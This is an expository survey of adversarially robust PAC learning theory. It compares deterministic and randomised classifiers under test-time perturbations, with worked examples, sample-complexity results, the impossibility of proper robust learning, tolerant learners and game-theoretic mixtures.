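# Randomised and deterministic learners under adversarial perturbation in PAC learning theory

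## PAC learning, perturbed inputs and the places where randomness can enter

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical framework for working out how many labelled examples a learning procedure needs before its predictions become reliable. It builds on work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the early 1970s and by Leslie Valiant in 1984. The ordinary framework assumes that test inputs reach the classifier unaltered. Adversarially robust PAC learning instead allows an adversary to change each test input, within stated limits, to cause a mistake. The problem drew wide attention after researchers found in 2013 that changes too slight for a person to notice could make neural networks mislabel a picture. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) also gives a physical example, in which small stickers on traffic signs mislead self-driving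 cars.

A designer can respond to an adversary that perturbs inputs with a single fixed rule that labels the input correctly under every permitted perturbation. Alternatively, the designer can draw the classifier at random, or assume that the perturbation is random, and require the correct label only with high probability. Theorems about these approaches are mostly compatible, though they often appear to conflict because they place the randomness in different parts of the problem.

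### What a PAC learner promises

In PAC learning, a learner receives m labelled examples (x, y), drawn independently from an unknown distribution D, where x is an input and y is one of two labels. It outputs a classifier h, a function from inputs to labels. The error of h is the probability that h(x) ≠ y on a fresh example from D. A hypothesis class H, which is a set of candidate classifiers fixed in advance, such as all neural networks of a given shape, sets the standard that the learner has to meet.

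The accuracy parameter ε is the error the learner is allowed, and the confidence parameter δ is the probability with which it may fail because the training sample is unrepresentative. In the realisable setting, some hypothesis in H has zero error, and the learner must output a classifier with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample. The agnostic setting does not assume a perfect hypothesis, so the learner's error must instead be within ε of that of the best hypothesis in H. If that hypothesis errs on 10 per cent of examples and ε is 2 per cent, the learner may err on up to 12 per cent. In both settings, a single sample size m must work for every distribution D, and the smallest such m is the sample complexity.

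Thresholds on a line show how such a guarantee comes about. The inputs are real numbers, and the hypothesis with threshold t gives label 1 to every x ≥ t and label 0 to every other input. In the realisable setting, the learner can put its threshold at the smallest training input with label 1, or to the right of everything if the sample has none. It then errs only on inputs between the true threshold and its own. If at least one training example falls in the interval immediately to the right of the true threshold that holds a fraction ε of the distribution, the error is at most ε. All m examples miss this interval with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), so ln(1/δ)/ε examples suffice. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 93 examples for any D.

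For richer classes, the number of examples needed also depends on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning the two labels to those points, some hypothesis in the class produces that assignment. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds shatter any single point, since t can go on either side of it. They shatter no pair, because if a < b, no threshold gives a the label 1 and b the label 0. Their VC dimension is therefore 1. Halfspaces in n dimensions, which split the space by a flat boundary, have VC dimension n + 1.

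A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. The sample complexity is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realisable setting and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) compare robust learners against these classical rates in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*.

A proper learner must output a member of H. An improper learner may output any function, such as a majority vote over several members of H, but its error is still compared only with the errors of members of H. The distinction matters much more for learnability with an adversary than in ordinary PAC learning, where it matters little because a proper rule, choosing the hypothesis with the fewest training errors, learns every class of finite VC dimension.

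### The perturbation map and the robust risk

A perturbation map U assigns to each input x the set U(x) of inputs that the adversary may substitute for it. The learner knows U, and the theory assumes little about U except that U(x) is non-empty. For images, U usually lets each pixel value change by at most a fixed amount r. Suppose the inputs are medical scans of 28 × 28 pixels with whole-number grey levels from 0 to 255, label 1 means "shows an abnormality", and r = 4. Each pixel can then take up to nine values, so U(x) holds up to 9^784 images, a number with 749 digits. They would all look like the same scan to a doctor, and a robust classifier has to give all of them the original's label.

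The robust risk of a deterministic classifier h is the probability that it fails this test on a random example:

robust risk of h = E over (x, y) of [ sup over z in U(x) of 1[h(z) ≠ y] ]

Here E is the average over examples from D, the indicator 1[·] equals 1 when the statement inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and sup (supremum) is in effect the largest value over the set. The outer bracket equals 1 if h mislabels even one altered input in U(x). A scan with one mislabelled image among its 9^784 variants therefore counts as much as a scan whose variants are all mislabelled.

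When U(x) contains only x itself, the robust risk is the ordinary error. Enlarging the sets U(x) never lowers it. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of adversaries*, describe the adversary's effect by replacing h with a classifier that keeps the label of h at x where h is constant on U(x) and outputs a third value, "always wrong", everywhere else. For a threshold on the line and an adversary who can shift an input by r in either direction, the always-wrong zone is a band of width 2r around the threshold. Any example in the band counts as an error, whatever its label.

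The same rewriting can change a class's VC dimension. Cullina and colleagues show that the dimension of halfspaces stays at n + 1 when the adversary moves inputs within a ball of one of the standard norms, but they also construct classes and adversaries for which the rewriting makes the dimension arbitrarily larger or smaller.

Robust PAC learning uses the definitions of ordinary PAC learning, with robust risk in place of error. The training examples are clean, and the adversary acts only at test time. Realisability is a much stronger assumption here because some hypothesis in H must have zero robust risk. For thresholds, this requires a gap of at least 2r between the two classes. In the agnostic setting, the learner must achieve robust risk close to the lowest in H, which may be high.

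The obvious learner is robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), which picks the hypothesis in H with the fewest robust errors on the training sample. It is the formal counterpart of adversarial training. RERM is a proper learner, meaning that it always outputs a hypothesis in H. No proper learner succeeds for some classes of VC dimension 1, so RERM fails on them.

### Which label counts as correct

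In the robust risk, y is the label of the original input x, so h is robust at x if h(z) = y for every z in U(x). An alternative definition compares h(z) with the true label of the altered input z. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls these two definitions "constant in the ball" and "exact in the ball", respectively. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) calls them corrupted-instance and error-region risk, and lists a third, prediction change, which compares h(z) with h(x) and does not use the true label.

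The original-label and true-label definitions agree if no permitted alteration changes the true label, as one would hope for imperceptible changes to a picture. Otherwise, the risks they assign can differ by the maximum possible amount. For example, when inputs are strings of bits and the true label is the parity of some chosen bits (whether an odd or even number of them are 1), flipping one chosen bit changes the true label. Against an adversary who may flip a single bit, the true function therefore has robust risk 1 under the original-label definition and 0 under the true-label definition.

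That looks like a strong point against using the original label, and both Gourdeau and colleagues and Diochnos and colleagues prefer the alternative for their own theory. But evaluating the alternative requires the true labels of altered inputs, which the training data do not contain. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the original label for this reason. The original-label version also makes sense in the agnostic setting, where there may be no true function.

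The choice of definition affects what is learnable. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that, under the true-label definition, no non-trivial class on bit strings is learnable for all distributions from a polynomial number of random examples, even if the adversary can flip only one bit. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that, under the original-label definition, every class of finite VC dimension is learnable for every perturbation map. An example from the first paper helps to explain how these results are compatible.

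Let c₁ return the first bit of a string and c₂ the second, and let D produce only strings whose first two bits agree. Training samples cannot distinguish c₁ from c₂, but flipping either of those bits makes them disagree. Whatever classifier the learner outputs, its true-label risks with respect to c₁ and c₂ therefore add up to at least 1, so for one of the two targets it fails on at least half of all examples. If risk is instead measured against the original label, with H = {c₁, c₂}, the adversary can flip the first bit against c₁ and the second against c₂, so both have robust risk 1. An agnostic learner only has to match the best classifier in H, so any output is good enough. The agnostic guarantee is easy to meet here because the benchmark is so poor, and meeting it does not imply low robust risk.

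Montasser, Hanneke and Shaeiri all use the original label. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) also use it in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, and point out that zero risk is then possible only if the two classes lie at least twice the adversary's radius apart.

### Training, prediction and perturbation

In every PAC guarantee, the training sample is drawn at random, and δ accounts for that randomness. Randomness can also enter in training, in prediction, or in the perturbation.

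A randomised learner uses random bits during training, but it often outputs a deterministic classifier. In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026), the learner draws many random resamples of its training data, runs RERM on each, and returns the majority vote of the resulting hypotheses. The vote uses no randomness after training, so it gives the same input the same label on every call, and the robust risk applies to it as to any fixed classifier.

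Hanneke and Shaeiri's related algorithm has two versions. The exact version is deterministic and runs RERM on every subset of the training sample, then combines the results by voting. Because even 20 examples have more than a million subsets, the other version samples subsets at random, and it reaches the same order of robust risk with high probability. Randomness reduces the computation but plays no part in the prediction.

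A randomised classifier may label the same input differently on different calls. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues define it as a map from each input to a probability distribution over labels, and each prediction is sampled from that distribution. A mixture, for example, draws one classifier from a set for each prediction. Adding noise to a network's weights, or to the input before a fixed classifier labels it, also amounts to drawing a deterministic classifier from a distribution. Training can produce such a distribution without using any random bits.

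A classifier can add noise to its input and still be deterministic. Randomised smoothing returns the label that a base classifier gives most often under added noise, and if the probabilities are computed exactly, that label is a fixed function of the input.

Finally, the perturbation may be random. The altered input z is then drawn from a probability distribution over U(x), as it might be with sensor noise, rather than chosen as the worst case. Both the learner and the classifier can still be deterministic. The question of whether "randomisation helps" therefore has no definite answer unless it is clear which source of randomness is meant.

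### The order of the adversary and the draw

For a randomised classifier the robust risk is ambiguous, because the definition has to state whether the adversary picks z before or after the draw of the classifier. Let μ be a probability distribution over deterministic classifiers. The two readings are:

adversary-first risk = E over (x, y) of [ sup over z in U(x) of Pr over h from μ of [h(z) ≠ y] ]

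draw-first risk = E over (x, y) of [ E over h from μ of [ sup over z in U(x) of 1[h(z) ≠ y] ] ]

Under the adversary-first reading, the adversary must commit to one z that works against as many of the possible classifiers as it can. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues adopt this reading. Their adversary has access to the classifier's architecture, preprocessing and gradients and can query the classifier without limit, but it neither knows nor controls the random draw behind a prediction.

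The adversary in the draw-first reading sees which h was drawn and chooses z for that h. Swapping the order of the two averages shows that the draw-first risk is the average robust risk of a classifier drawn from μ. If μ puts all its weight on one classifier, the risk under either reading equals that classifier's robust risk.

The adversary-first risk never exceeds the draw-first risk, and the proof takes one line. For every z in U(x),

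Pr over h of [h(z) ≠ y] = E over h of 1[h(z) ≠ y] ≤ E over h of [ sup over z′ in U(x) of 1[h(z′) ≠ y] ],

and since the right-hand side does not depend on z, the inequality survives when one takes the supremum over z on the left and then averages over examples.

A small example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that D produces one labelled input (x, y), and that U(x) contains x and two altered inputs, z₁ and z₂. Classifier f₁ errs only at z₁, classifier f₂ errs only at z₂, and a fair coin toss determines which of them makes the prediction.

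An adversary who moves first can choose z₁ to fool f₁ or z₂ to fool f₂. Either choice causes an error with probability 1/2, which is the adversary-first risk. An adversary who sees the coin first plays z₁ against f₁ and z₂ against f₂ and always causes an error, so the draw-first risk is 1. With k equally likely classifiers, each with its own separate weak point, the adversary-first risk is 1/k and the draw-first risk is still 1. If all k classifiers shared a weak point, both risks would be 1, so randomising would not help.

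The same two risks appear in the analysis of learners whose final output is deterministic. In the realisable setting, Montasser considers the distribution over hypotheses that RERM produces from independent random samples of n examples. Its adversary-first risk shrinks like d/n, up to logarithmic factors, but its draw-first risk can stay above a fixed constant however large n becomes. Each hypothesis may well err somewhere near most test inputs, but for a typical input few hypotheses err at the same perturbed point z, so a vote among them can succeed where the individual hypotheses fail.

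### Four positions on what to ask for

With these definitions the main positions take a sentence each.

- **A fixed rule for every perturbation.** The learner should output one deterministic classifier that gives the label y to every z in U(x) on all but a small fraction of examples, so the measure is robust risk.
- **A random classifier.** The predictor should draw its classifier afresh for each prediction, so that no z chosen beforehand fools more than a small share of the draws, and the measure is adversary-first risk.
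- **A random perturbation.** A classifier should pass on an example if it errs on at most a fraction ρ of the perturbations of x under a fixed distribution, a requirement known as probabilistic robustness at level ρ.
- **An adversary who chooses among noise distributions.** The adversary should pick a distribution over altered inputs from a permitted set, chance should then draw z from it, and the loss should be the highest probability of error that any permitted distribution produces, the distributional adversarial loss.

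For a deterministic classifier, the distributional loss equals the loss inside the robust risk if the permitted distributions are exactly the point masses on U(x). If only one distribution is permitted, the adversary has no choice, and the loss is the average error under that noise.

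## The case for one deterministic rule that withstands every perturbation

A deterministic classifier with a robust risk of 1 per cent correctly labels every permitted perturbation in U(x) for 99 per cent of inputs x. On those inputs, an attacker gains nothing from a copy of the classifier, more computing time or more attempts, because there is no misclassified perturbation to find. The guarantee also needs no assumption about which perturbations are likely.

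Repeating an input can help an attacker against a random classifier, but not against a fixed rule, which always gives that input the same label. If a random classifier mislabels some z with probability 0.1, ten independent calls on z produce at least one error with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

The record of practical defences supports requiring robustness to every perturbation. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that many heuristic defences looked sound until they were broken by stronger attacks or by attacks adapted to the defence. Testing a classifier against known attacks gives no assurance about new ones, whereas a bound on robust risk covers every attack that stays inside U(x). That assurance depends on whether U describes the attacker correctly.

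### RERM as idealised adversarial training

On training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_m, y_m), the quantity that RERM minimises over H is the empirical robust risk:

(1/m) · Σ over i of [ sup over z in U(xᵢ) of 1[h(z) ≠ yᵢ] ]

For a neural network, U(xᵢ) contains far too many images for anyone to evaluate the supremum exactly, and the 0–1 loss provides no useful gradient. Adversarial training therefore searches for a perturbation of each training input that the current network handles badly, then adjusts the network to fit the perturbed input under a smoother loss. Montasser treats such methods as heuristics that implement RERM, so where RERM itself fails, better optimisation cannot fix the problem.

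The usual justification for RERM is uniform convergence, which means that with enough examples, the empirical robust risk of every h in H is close to its true robust risk. The hypothesis with the lowest empirical robust risk is then nearly the best overall. Whether uniform convergence holds depends on the robust loss class, which contains, for each h, the function that maps (x, y) to 1 if h errs somewhere on U(x) and to 0 otherwise. Cullina and colleagues call the VC dimension of this class the adversarial VC dimension. If it is finite, RERM learns H with a sample size that grows linearly in it.

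Experiments gave some reason for doubt. In neural networks, the gap between training and test error is often much larger for robust error than for ordinary error. Hanneke and Shaeiri also mention robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training lowers the robust loss on the training data but worsens performance on new data.

### How the robust losses outgrow the class

In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) construct classes of VC dimension 1 whose adversarial VC dimension is arbitrarily large.

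The points x₁ and x₂ are far enough apart that the ordinary balls U(x₁) and U(x₂) around them do not overlap. Two further points, a₁ and b₁, lie in U(x₁), and two more, a₂ and b₂, lie in U(x₂). Each of four hypotheses assigns label 0 to its own short list of these points and label 1 to everything else. The correct label of both x₁ and x₂ is 1.

| Hypothesis | Points it labels 0 | Robustly correct at x₁ | Robustly correct at x₂ |
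|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | none | yes | yes |
| h₁₀ | a₁ | no | yes |
| h₀₁ | a₂ | yes | no |
| h₁₁ | b₁ and b₂ | no | no |

All four combinations of robust success and failure occur, so the robust loss class shatters the two examples and the adversarial VC dimension is at least 2. The ordinary VC dimension is still 1, because shattering points p and q would require one hypothesis that labels both 0 and another that labels p 0 and q 1. Both hypotheses would then have p on their lists, but no point appears on two lists.

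With three inputs there are eight hypotheses and twelve weak points, four in each ball. With m inputs there are 2^m hypotheses, and a ball in Euclidean space has room for as many weak points as needed. The VC dimension stays at 1, while the adversarial VC dimension is at least m. If a sample covers only a few of the m inputs, some hypothesis is robustly correct on every sampled input but not on any of the others, so its empirical robust risk is almost useless as an estimate of its true robust risk.

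This does not yet defeat every proper learner, since one could always return the hypothesis with no weak points.

### Why no proper learner succeeds

Montasser and colleagues keep only hypotheses that are weak somewhere, so none is robust on every input. Suppose there are six inputs, all with correct label 1, and keep the hypotheses that have a weak point near exactly two of them. There are fifteen, one for each pair of inputs. If the data distribution is uniform over any four of the inputs, the only hypothesis with zero robust risk is the one whose weak points lie near the other two.

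Suppose the learner receives two examples and they are different inputs. Of the four unseen inputs, two can occur at test time and two cannot, but the sample contains no information about which are which. A proper learner has to return a hypothesis that is weak near two of the six inputs. It can keep the weak points away from the inputs it has seen, but then it has to choose two of the four unseen inputs blindly. If all choices of the distribution are equally likely, on average one of the two weak inputs can occur at test time. That input has probability 1/4, so the expected robust risk is 1/4. If both examples are the same input, the learner has less information and the expected robust risk is higher.

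The general version uses 3m inputs, hypotheses that are each weak near exactly m of them, and distributions that are uniform over 2m of them. For every proper learner with m examples, some such distribution gives an expected robust risk of at least 1/4, and a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof then combines a separate copy of the construction for every m into a single class, to rule out success at any sample size. Each copy's hypotheses are wrong on the inputs of all the other copies, so choosing a hypothesis from another copy does not help. The combined class still has VC dimension 1.

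The proper learner knows U and H completely, including where every weak point lies, but it fails because it must return a member of H. The majority vote of any three of the fifteen hypotheses has zero robust risk under all fifteen distributions and requires no training data. No point is weak for two of the three, so at least two of them return label 1 at every input. The vote is not in H, because every member of H has a weak point and the vote has none.

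The perturbation sets here are ordinary balls, but the hypothesis class is artificial. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether the same gap between proper and improper learning exists for particular neural network architectures, so the theorem does not show that adversarial training of a given network must fail. It does rule out any general proof, based on the VC dimension alone, that adversarial training works.

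### An improper learner for every class of finite VC dimension

The same 2019 paper proves that every class H of finite VC dimension d is robustly learnable under every perturbation map, provided the learner may output a predictor outside H. The learner returns a majority vote over members of H, as in the three-voter example, but it must use the data to choose those members. In the realisable case, the learner proceeds as follows.

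The learner builds a pool of hypotheses by running RERM on every subset of n training examples, where n is of order d. With m examples in total, the pool contains at most (em/n)^n hypotheses, and all the voters come from it.

The learner then inflates the training sample by adding every perturbation of every input, with the label of the original input. The inflated sample may be infinite, but because the pool is finite, the learner can group the perturbed points by which pool members mislabel them and keep one representative of each group. If a vote of pool members is correct on every representative, it is also correct on every perturbed point.

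The number of representatives depends on the dual VC dimension d*, the size of the largest set of hypotheses for which every pattern of labels occurs at some input. When m > 2d, there are at most (e²m/d)^(d·d*) representatives.

Boosting combines moderately accurate hypotheses into an accurate vote. In each round, the algorithm weights the representatives, finds a pool member that errs on less than a third of the total weight, and shifts weight towards the representatives that member got wrong.

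The proof has to show that the pool always contains such a member. If n representatives are drawn at random according to the weights, then by ordinary PAC theory there is at least one possible draw for which every hypothesis in H that is correct on all n points errs on less than a third of the weight. The points in such a draw are perturbations of at most n training inputs. RERM run on those training examples returns a hypothesis, already in the pool, that is correct on all their perturbations, including the n drawn points. The argument uses only ordinary error on perturbed points, so no single voter has to be robust.

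After a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of representatives, at least 5/9 of the voters classify each representative correctly, so the majority vote makes no robust error on the training sample.

The number of voters still grows with m, which would make the final bound worse. To avoid this, draw N of them at random, with N of order d*, and keep only those. The dual VC dimension limits how much the share of correct votes can change at all points simultaneously, and this choice of N keeps the change below 1/18. The share was at least 5/9 before the draw, so it stays above 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, and the smaller vote still has a correct majority everywhere. The random draw only proves that a suitable subset of voters exists; the learner can choose one deterministically, and prediction involves no randomness.

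**Bounding the risk by compression.** Each remaining voter is the output of RERM on n training examples, so k = nN examples, a number of order d·d*, determine the whole vote. Fix which k examples these are. The other m − k are then fresh test cases, and a classifier with robust risk above ε passes all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m − k). There are at most m^k ways to choose the k examples in order, and adding up the failure probabilities gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

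robust risk ≤ (k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

With k = 100 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 9.3 per cent for 10,000 examples and 1.2 per cent for 100,000. The bound does not depend on the adversarial VC dimension, so the learner's guarantee holds even where uniform convergence fails.

The resulting sample size is of order d·d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors, plus log(1/δ)/ε. For linear separators d* is of the same order as d, and for many other natural classes it is at most polynomial in d. In general it can be exponential in d. The only bound that holds for every class is d* < 2^(d+1), which allows d* to be as large as 2,047 when d = 10. Montasser and colleagues asked whether the exponential dependence was necessary. The question remained open until 2026, when Montasser and Hanneke and Shaeiri proved bounds linear in d.

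### From the realisable to the agnostic case

If no hypothesis in H has zero robust risk, the learner first uses RERM to find the largest part of the training sample on which some hypothesis makes no robust error. It then applies a learner for the realisable case to this part.

The realisable learner needs only modest accuracy. Let M be the number of examples it needs to reach a robust risk of at most 1/3 with probability at least 2/3. For any weighting of the selected examples, there is a sequence of M of them from which the learner produces a classifier with weighted robust risk at most 1/3. Boosting combines such classifiers, this time reweighting whole examples according to robust loss. After 1 + 48 ln(s) rounds on s selected examples, more than half of the classifiers are robustly correct on each example, so their majority vote is too.

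The vote can err only on the examples the learner set aside, and no member of H could have erred on fewer, because the selected part was as large as possible. A compression argument extends this comparison to the true distribution, with a sample size of order M/ε², up to logarithmic factors, plus log(1/δ)/ε². Montasser and colleagues adapt the reduction from work on ordinary PAC learning by David, Moran and Yehudayoff. It works with any realisable robust learner, so every later improvement in the realisable case carries over to the agnostic one.

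### Halfspaces, and classes of infinite VC dimension

Proper learning works for some important classes, including halfspaces. Cullina and colleagues' norm-ball adversary leaves the VC dimension of halfspaces unchanged, so robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) learns them with about as many examples as ordinary learning requires.

Halfspaces differ from the artificial class because of their geometry. Suppose a halfspace gives label 1 to every x with w·x ≥ b. Within a ball of radius r, the adversary can lower w·x by at most r‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the dual of the norm that defines the ball. An example with label 1 is therefore robustly correct exactly when w·x ≥ b + r‖w‖, which again describes a halfspace. The adversary in effect shifts the boundary by a fixed amount and has no isolated weak points to exploit.

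Conversely, a class may be robustly learnable even though its VC dimension is infinite. Let H contain every possible function and let U(x) be the entire input space. A robust classifier must then be constant, so the learner only has to choose between "always 1" and "always 0", and one example is enough in the realisable case. In a less extreme case, the inputs have infinitely many features and the adversary can corrupt all but p of them. A learner that ignores the corruptible features can learn halfspaces through the origin from a number of examples proportional to p. The VC dimension of H does not reflect any of this because its definition does not involve U.

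### A learner that uses the whole perturbation map

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, look for a learner that is close to optimal for each pair of hypothesis class H and perturbation set U. They begin with a weakness of adversarial training and their own 2019 learner, which is that both use U only at the training inputs. They call such learners local learners.

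Their counterexample consists of many triples of points: an input with label 1, an input with label 0, and a point z between them. In each triple the adversary can reach z from exactly one of the two inputs, and a coin toss, made once when the problem is set up, decides which. The class H fixes the labels of the two inputs and allows every labelling of the points z. On triples that do not appear in its training data, a local learner can only guess the label of z, and for some outcome of the coin tosses its expected robust risk is at least 1/6, whatever the sample size. A learner that knows all of U can look up which input leads to z and needs no examples. (H has infinite VC dimension here, so this does not contradict the 2019 theorem.)

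The proposed learner works on a graph. Each vertex is a data set of n examples that some hypothesis in H labels with no robust error. An edge joins two data sets that share n − 1 examples if their remaining examples, (x, y) and (x̃, ỹ), have opposite labels and some point z belongs to both U(x) and U(x̃). Each edge represents an ambiguity, because a learner trained on the n − 1 shared examples and then given z cannot rule out either label.

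An orientation of the graph points every edge towards one of its two data sets, which fixes a prediction for every ambiguous z. The learner adds each possible source of z to its training sample and checks which labels remain possible. If both do, it predicts the label in the data set the arrow points to. When one example of a data set is the test example and the rest are the training sample, the adversary can fool the learner if at least one of that example's arrows points away from the data set. The test example is equally likely to be any of the n, so the expected robust risk is at most the largest number of examples with an arrow pointing away in any data set, divided by n. The optimal learner uses an orientation that minimises this largest number.

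Any other learner also induces an orientation of the graph, which leads to the optimality theorem. Given 2n − 1 examples, the graph learner's worst-case expected robust risk is at most four times that of any learner with n examples. The same graph yields a dimension that is finite exactly when H is robustly learnable under U, and that determines the realisable sample size up to logarithmic factors. This dimension characterises robust learnability much more sharply than the VC dimension does, but it hardly provides a practical method, because the graph may have infinitely many vertices and edges, and constructing it requires knowing every data set that H can label robustly.

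### Tolerance about the size of the perturbation

A simpler learner becomes possible if the benchmark is slightly weaker. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, observe that a designer rarely knows exactly how large a harmless perturbation can be. Demanding the best achievable risk at radius r, and not at 1.1r, means aiming precisely at a target that someone chose somewhat arbitrarily. Their tolerant learner has to satisfy

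robust risk at radius r ≤ lowest robust risk in H at radius (1 + γ)r, plus ε,

where γ > 0 is the tolerance. The output must still withstand every perturbation up to r. Only the comparison changes, since the hypotheses in H now face a stronger adversary than the learner does.

The first algorithm resembles methods already used in practice. It replaces each training input with a random point from the ball of radius (1 + γ)r around it and runs an ordinary, non-robust PAC learner on the result. It then smooths the learned hypothesis h by labelling each point z with the majority label of h in the ball of radius γr around z.

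Smoothing helps because, for any z within distance r of an input x, the small ball around z lies inside the large ball around x. In p dimensions, the small ball fills a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^p of the large ball's volume. If the errors of h occupy less than a third of that fraction of the large ball, they occupy less than a third of the small ball, wherever z is. The majority label is then right at every z, so a low enough average error under random noise guarantees a correct prediction under every perturbation within distance r. In practice one would estimate the majority from random samples, which makes prediction random again.

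Without tolerance, the method can fail on thresholds. If half of the probability is at −1 with label 0, half is at 1 with label 1, and the adversary can move inputs by any distance less than 1, then only the threshold at 0 has zero robust risk. A learner trained on randomly perturbed points would find it only by drawing the point 0, which has probability zero.

The sample size is linear in the VC dimension, but in p-dimensional Euclidean space it also includes a factor of (1 + 1/γ)^p. For γ = 0.1, this factor is 121 in two dimensions and 11^784 for images of 784 pixels. The method also requires some hypothesis in H to have zero robust risk at the larger radius. Ashtiani and colleagues remove both limitations with a second, more complicated algorithm that combines smoothing with boosting and compression. This algorithm replaces the exponential factor with one of order p·log(1 + 1/γ), avoids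 dependence on d*, and works in the agnostic setting.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, obtain a similar sample size in the realisable case by running RERM against the larger radius and then smoothing the result. They call the output "almost proper" because it is one hypothesis from H with its small irregularities removed by a vote. They also prove that the smoothing step is unavoidable in general, since even for Euclidean balls and VC dimension 1, there are classes that no proper learner can learn tolerantly. The linear bounds of 2026 hold without any tolerance, so in the realisable case the main remaining advantage of tolerance is a simpler learner and a simpler output.

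### Objections to the worst-case requirement

One objection is that a designer who wants a network of a certain architecture may have little use for a vote over many such networks, which takes more storage and computation. The impossibility theorem makes outputs outside H unavoidable for general guarantees. Montasser and colleagues replied in 2019 that the field should consider bagging and other ensemble methods instead of continuing to assume a single minimiser, and the 2026 algorithms do use bagging. The smoothed output of the 2025 tolerant learner departs less from H, but each prediction requires many evaluations of the underlying hypothesis.

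Computation is a more serious difficulty. The 2019 learner makes on the order of m^d calls to RERM, or about a billion for 1,000 examples and d = 3, and its boosting step needs time and memory of order m^(d·d*). Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that the rule might not be practical and say that they ignored computation. Their theorem is best read as a result about what can be learned from the data. Later learners need far fewer calls, but they still treat RERM as a black box, and for neural networks adversarial training only approximates it. A practitioner who substitutes adversarial training for RERM loses the formal guarantee without a separate proof that the optimisation succeeded.

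The worst-case requirement may also be too conservative, since it ignores how unlikely a weak point is to arise. A deliberate attacker will look for that point, but the requirement is hard to defend for sensor noise.

 

The choice of U is open to the same criticism. Ashtiani and colleagues call the reliance on one fixed perturbation type a major drawback, because a learner cannot realistically know which type it will face. If U is too small, the guarantee does not cover attacks outside it, and if U is too large, every hypothesis in H may have a high robust risk, so matching the best of them guarantees little. Tolerance helps when the radius is uncertain, but not when the kind of change is uncertain, such as a rotation where the designer expected altered pixels. Other researchers have studied learners that must withstand any one of a large collection of perturbation maps. Their guarantees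 need further assumptions, for example that the maps are nested, or that the learner has access to a perfect attack procedure that reveals a classifier's weak points.

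## The case for drawing the classifier at random

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who reveals a choice in advance always loses to a competent opponent, but a player who tosses a fair coin wins half the time, whatever the opponent does.

Robust classification is a zero-sum game in which the learner chooses a classifier, the adversary chooses a perturbation of each input, and the adversary gains exactly what the learner loses. A deterministic classifier is a pure strategy, and a probability distribution over classifiers is a mixed strategy. As in matching pennies, mixing can help only if the adversary has to choose before the learner draws a classifier, so the relevant measure is the adversary-first risk.

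*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) describes a case with three points on a line. Half of the examples are at 0 and have label 0. The other half have label 1 and are split evenly between −1 and 1. The adversary can move any input by up to 1. Classifier f₁ gives label 1 to everything left of −1/2, and f₂ gives label 1 to everything right of 1/2.

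Each classifier has an ordinary error of 1/4 and a robust risk of 1. The adversary moves the outer points to the middle, where both classifiers return label 0, and moves the middle point to whichever side the classifier labels 1. If a fair coin chooses between f₁ and f₂, the outer points are still misclassified, which adds 1/2 to the risk. But the adversary can move the middle point only to the left, where f₁ errs, or to the right, where f₂ errs. Either move causes an error half the time and adds 1/4, so the risk falls from 1 to 3/4.

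If the adversary always moved the middle point to the right, the learner could reduce the risk to 1/2 by always using f₁. The adversary prevents this by tossing a coin as well. Neither side can then gain by changing its strategy alone, so the two strategies form a mixed Nash equilibrium.

The mixture improves on f₁ and f₂, but a classifier that always returns label 0 has a lower robust risk than the mixture. It errs only on the outer points, so its robust risk is 1/2. The gain from mixing therefore depends on which deterministic classifiers the designer could use instead.

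### Learning a mixture when the corruptions are finite

Uriel Feige, Yishay Mansour and Robert Schapire turned this game into a learning problem in 2015. In their model, the adversary can replace each input with one of at most k corrupted versions, which need not be close to the original in any sense. For example, the adversary could be a spammer with k ways of rewriting a message. The learner receives clean training examples, knows the possible corruptions of each, and returns a mixture of hypotheses from H.

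Let Q be the learner's distribution over H, and let P be the adversary's strategy, which assigns to each input x a distribution over U(x). The value v of the game is the risk when both sides play optimally:

v = min over Q of max over P of (average error) = max over P of min over Q of (average error)

The two expressions are equal by the minimax principle for finite games. Since Q can have all its weight on one hypothesis, v is never higher than the lowest robust risk in H. Coming within ε of v, the value achieved by the best mixture, is therefore at least as demanding as coming within ε of the risk of the best single hypothesis.

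The algorithm finds a near-optimal mixture by playing the game repeatedly on the training sample:

1. Give every corrupted version of every training input the same weight.
2. Find the hypothesis in H with the lowest weighted error on the corrupted points, using ordinary empirical risk minimisation.
3. Multiply the weight of each corrupted point that this hypothesis mislabels by 1 + η, where η is a small positive number, and rescale so that every training input keeps the same total weight.
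4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, and predict by drawing one of the T hypotheses uniformly at random.

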